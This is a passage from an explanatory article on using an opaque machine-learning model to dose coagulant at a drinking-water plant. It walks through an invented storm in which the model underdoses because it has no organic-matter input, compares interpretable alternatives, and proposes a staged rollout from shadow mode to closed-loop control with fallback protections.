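If other safeguards fail, the plant can still stop poorly treated water from reaching customers. *Rapid gravity filtration operational performance assessment and diagnosis* (Upton et al., 2017) cites World Health Organization advice that turbidity before chlorination at large supplies should average below 0.2 NTU and not exceed 0.5 NTU. It also cites a best-practice target of 0.1 NTU. A plant could therefore sound an alarm at 0.15 NTU and divert the water at 0.3 NTU.

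Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council lists possible emergency measures in *10.2.1 Short-term evaluation of operational monitoring*, including shutting down the plant, diverting water, switching to another supply, reducing flow and adding disinfection elsewhere. Stopping the plant leaves the badly dosed water in the tank, so staff have to deal with it before restarting.

### An invented storm

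The plant in this example and its numbers are invented. It treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour from the river described above, and water takes 2.5 hours to pass through flocculation and settling. An opaque model sets the alum dose from turbidity, conductivity, pH and temperature. The plant does not measure organic matter. If settled turbidity exceeds 2 NTU or the model fails an earlier check, the plant switches to its backup, a fixed storm dose of 42 mg/L with lime.

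At hour 0, the dose is 20 mg/L, which is right for the water. A leaf catches on one turbidity meter, and the meter's reading jumps from 10 to 60 NTU within a minute. The other meter stays at 10. The sensor check rejects the 60 NTU reading because the river's turbidity has never changed that fast, and the dose stays the same.

By hour 1, rain has washed brown water out of a peat bog upstream. Turbidity is only 30 NTU, but the organic matter has raised the right dose to 40 mg/L, and the model recommends 25 mg/L.

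| Protection | Value at hour 1 | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | 30 and 31 NTU | Within 20% of each other | Passes |
| Distance from training data | 1.5 | 3.0 | Passes |
| 90% prediction interval | 21–29 mg/L | No more than 10 mg/L wide | Passes |
| Dose limits | 25 mg/L | 15–60 mg/L | Passes |
| Change in one hour | 5 mg/L | Approval needed above 5 mg/L | Passes |
| Settled turbidity | 1.0 NTU | 2 NTU | Backup stays off |
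| Filtered turbidity | 0.08 NTU | 0.3 NTU | No diversion |

The right dose is well outside the prediction interval, but this does not break the 90% guarantee, which allows one miss in ten.

The first badly dosed water leaves the settling tank at hour 3.5. Settled turbidity passes 2 NTU at hour 4, and the backup raises the dose to 42 mg/L and starts adding lime. The operator responds to the alarm, runs a jar test and approves a dose of 40 mg/L at hour 5. By then filtered turbidity has reached 0.3 NTU, so the plant sends the filtered water to waste. Badly dosed water keeps leaving the tank until hour 6.5, and the filters need another half hour to recover. Customers use 2,000 cubic metres of stored water in the meantime.

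At hour 8, while the operator is considering whether to return control to the model, the main flood arrives, with turbidity at 180 NTU and conductivity at 200 µS/cm. The distance from the training data is now about 18, so the model stays off.

The protections therefore worked for the leaf and the flood. But the model underdosed 3,000 cubic metres of water over three hours, and half of it passed through the filters before the diversion began and went to customers after disinfection. Its turbidity stayed below 0.3 NTU, but poorly coagulated water is more likely to carry parasites through a filter, and chlorine does little against *Cryptosporidium*.

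### Would a readable model or an explanation have caught it sooner?

A SHAP chart at hour 1 would probably have attributed most of the 5 mg/L increase to turbidity. Since turbidity had risen, the chart would have looked sensible and might have made an operator less likely to question the dose.

A readable equation using the same four measurements would also have given 25 mg/L. An operator who knew the equation and saw the brown water could have realised that it left out organic matter. They could have realised the same about the model from an on-screen list of its inputs. In closed-loop control, though, nobody has to look at the equation or the river at hour 1.

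Readability could have helped more before the model went into service. An engineer reviewing the model might have noticed that it had no input for organic matter and asked for an ultraviolet absorbance sensor months before the storm, though a list of inputs would again have been enough to show this. The equation is more useful than the list if the plant measures organic matter but the model barely responds to it, because a reviewer can see that the coefficient is very small. With an opaque model, someone has to enter readings typical of brown water and check whether the dose rises.

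During the storm, a faster measurement would have helped most. A streaming-current monitor would probably have shown a shortage of positive charge within five minutes of dosing. If the backup had taken over then, about 80 cubic metres would have received too little coagulant instead of 3,000. Storms also change pH and dissolved salts, which affect the monitor's readings, so the operator would still have needed a jar test.

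### From shadow mode to the pump

A utility can introduce a model in stages, giving it more control as evidence accumulates. In 2017, ASTM International published a standard for unmanned aircraft that use a run-time monitor with a complex controller. Advice for water plants is less specific. In August 2026, the engineering firm Carollo and its partners released a free guidebook to AI in potable reuse, the purification of wastewater for drinking. According to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers And Partners Release Artificial Intelligence And Machine Learning Guidebook*, many of the guidebook's principles also apply to conventional plants.

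The plan below combines ideas from water standards and aerospace practice. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the model does | Evidence needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, at least a year | Records recommendations | About 90% of jar-test results fall inside the intervals, and every protection works in simulated faults |
| Advisory mode, at least six months | Recommends doses to operators | Jar tests show who was right when operator and model disagreed |
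| Bounded closed-loop control, operator on duty | Sets the dose below 50 NTU, within 5 mg/L of the dose table | Six months without high settled turbidity caused by the dose, and successful takeovers by the backup |
| Wider closed-loop control | Sets the dose in any water for which it has good evidence | Continuing checks |

In shadow mode, staff need to run jar tests that include both the model's dose and the plant's, especially on days when the two differ most. Shadow mode is also a good time to count false alarms, since they don't yet disrupt the plant's operation.

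Even after the model handles 12 storms well, its failure rate in storms could still be as high as 22%, so it might stay in advisory mode during storms for years after it starts setting the dose on calm days. This would give up little of the coagulant savings, most of which probably come from calm days.

Retraining produces a new model, even if its name and screen stay the same. The new version should run in shadow mode beside the old one, and the plant should keep the old one ready to restore. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers do not have to re-verify the safety mechanism each time the primary controller changes. This applies to the dose limits, the backup and the turbidity shutdown. The distance threshold and the prediction interval depend on the particular model and its training data, so developers must recalculate both, using records left out of training.

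Developers also need to be careful with records from closed-loop periods, when the model sets the dose, because training a new version on those doses teaches it to copy the old one, including its mistakes. Jar-test results and settled turbidity provide independent evidence. A program that learns continuously would need a frozen copy to run the plant while another copy learned in the background.

The plant should write down in advance the conditions for reducing the model's control, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend for AI in industrial control generally. Some conditions are obvious, such as a new coagulant, a replaced sensor or an unexplained takeover by the backup. Others can be statistical. If the model's 90% intervals are working properly, about five of every 50 jar tests should fall outside them. Ten or more would do so by chance in only about one in 40 batches of 50, so a plant could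 respond to that result by returning the model to advisory mode until someone finds the cause.
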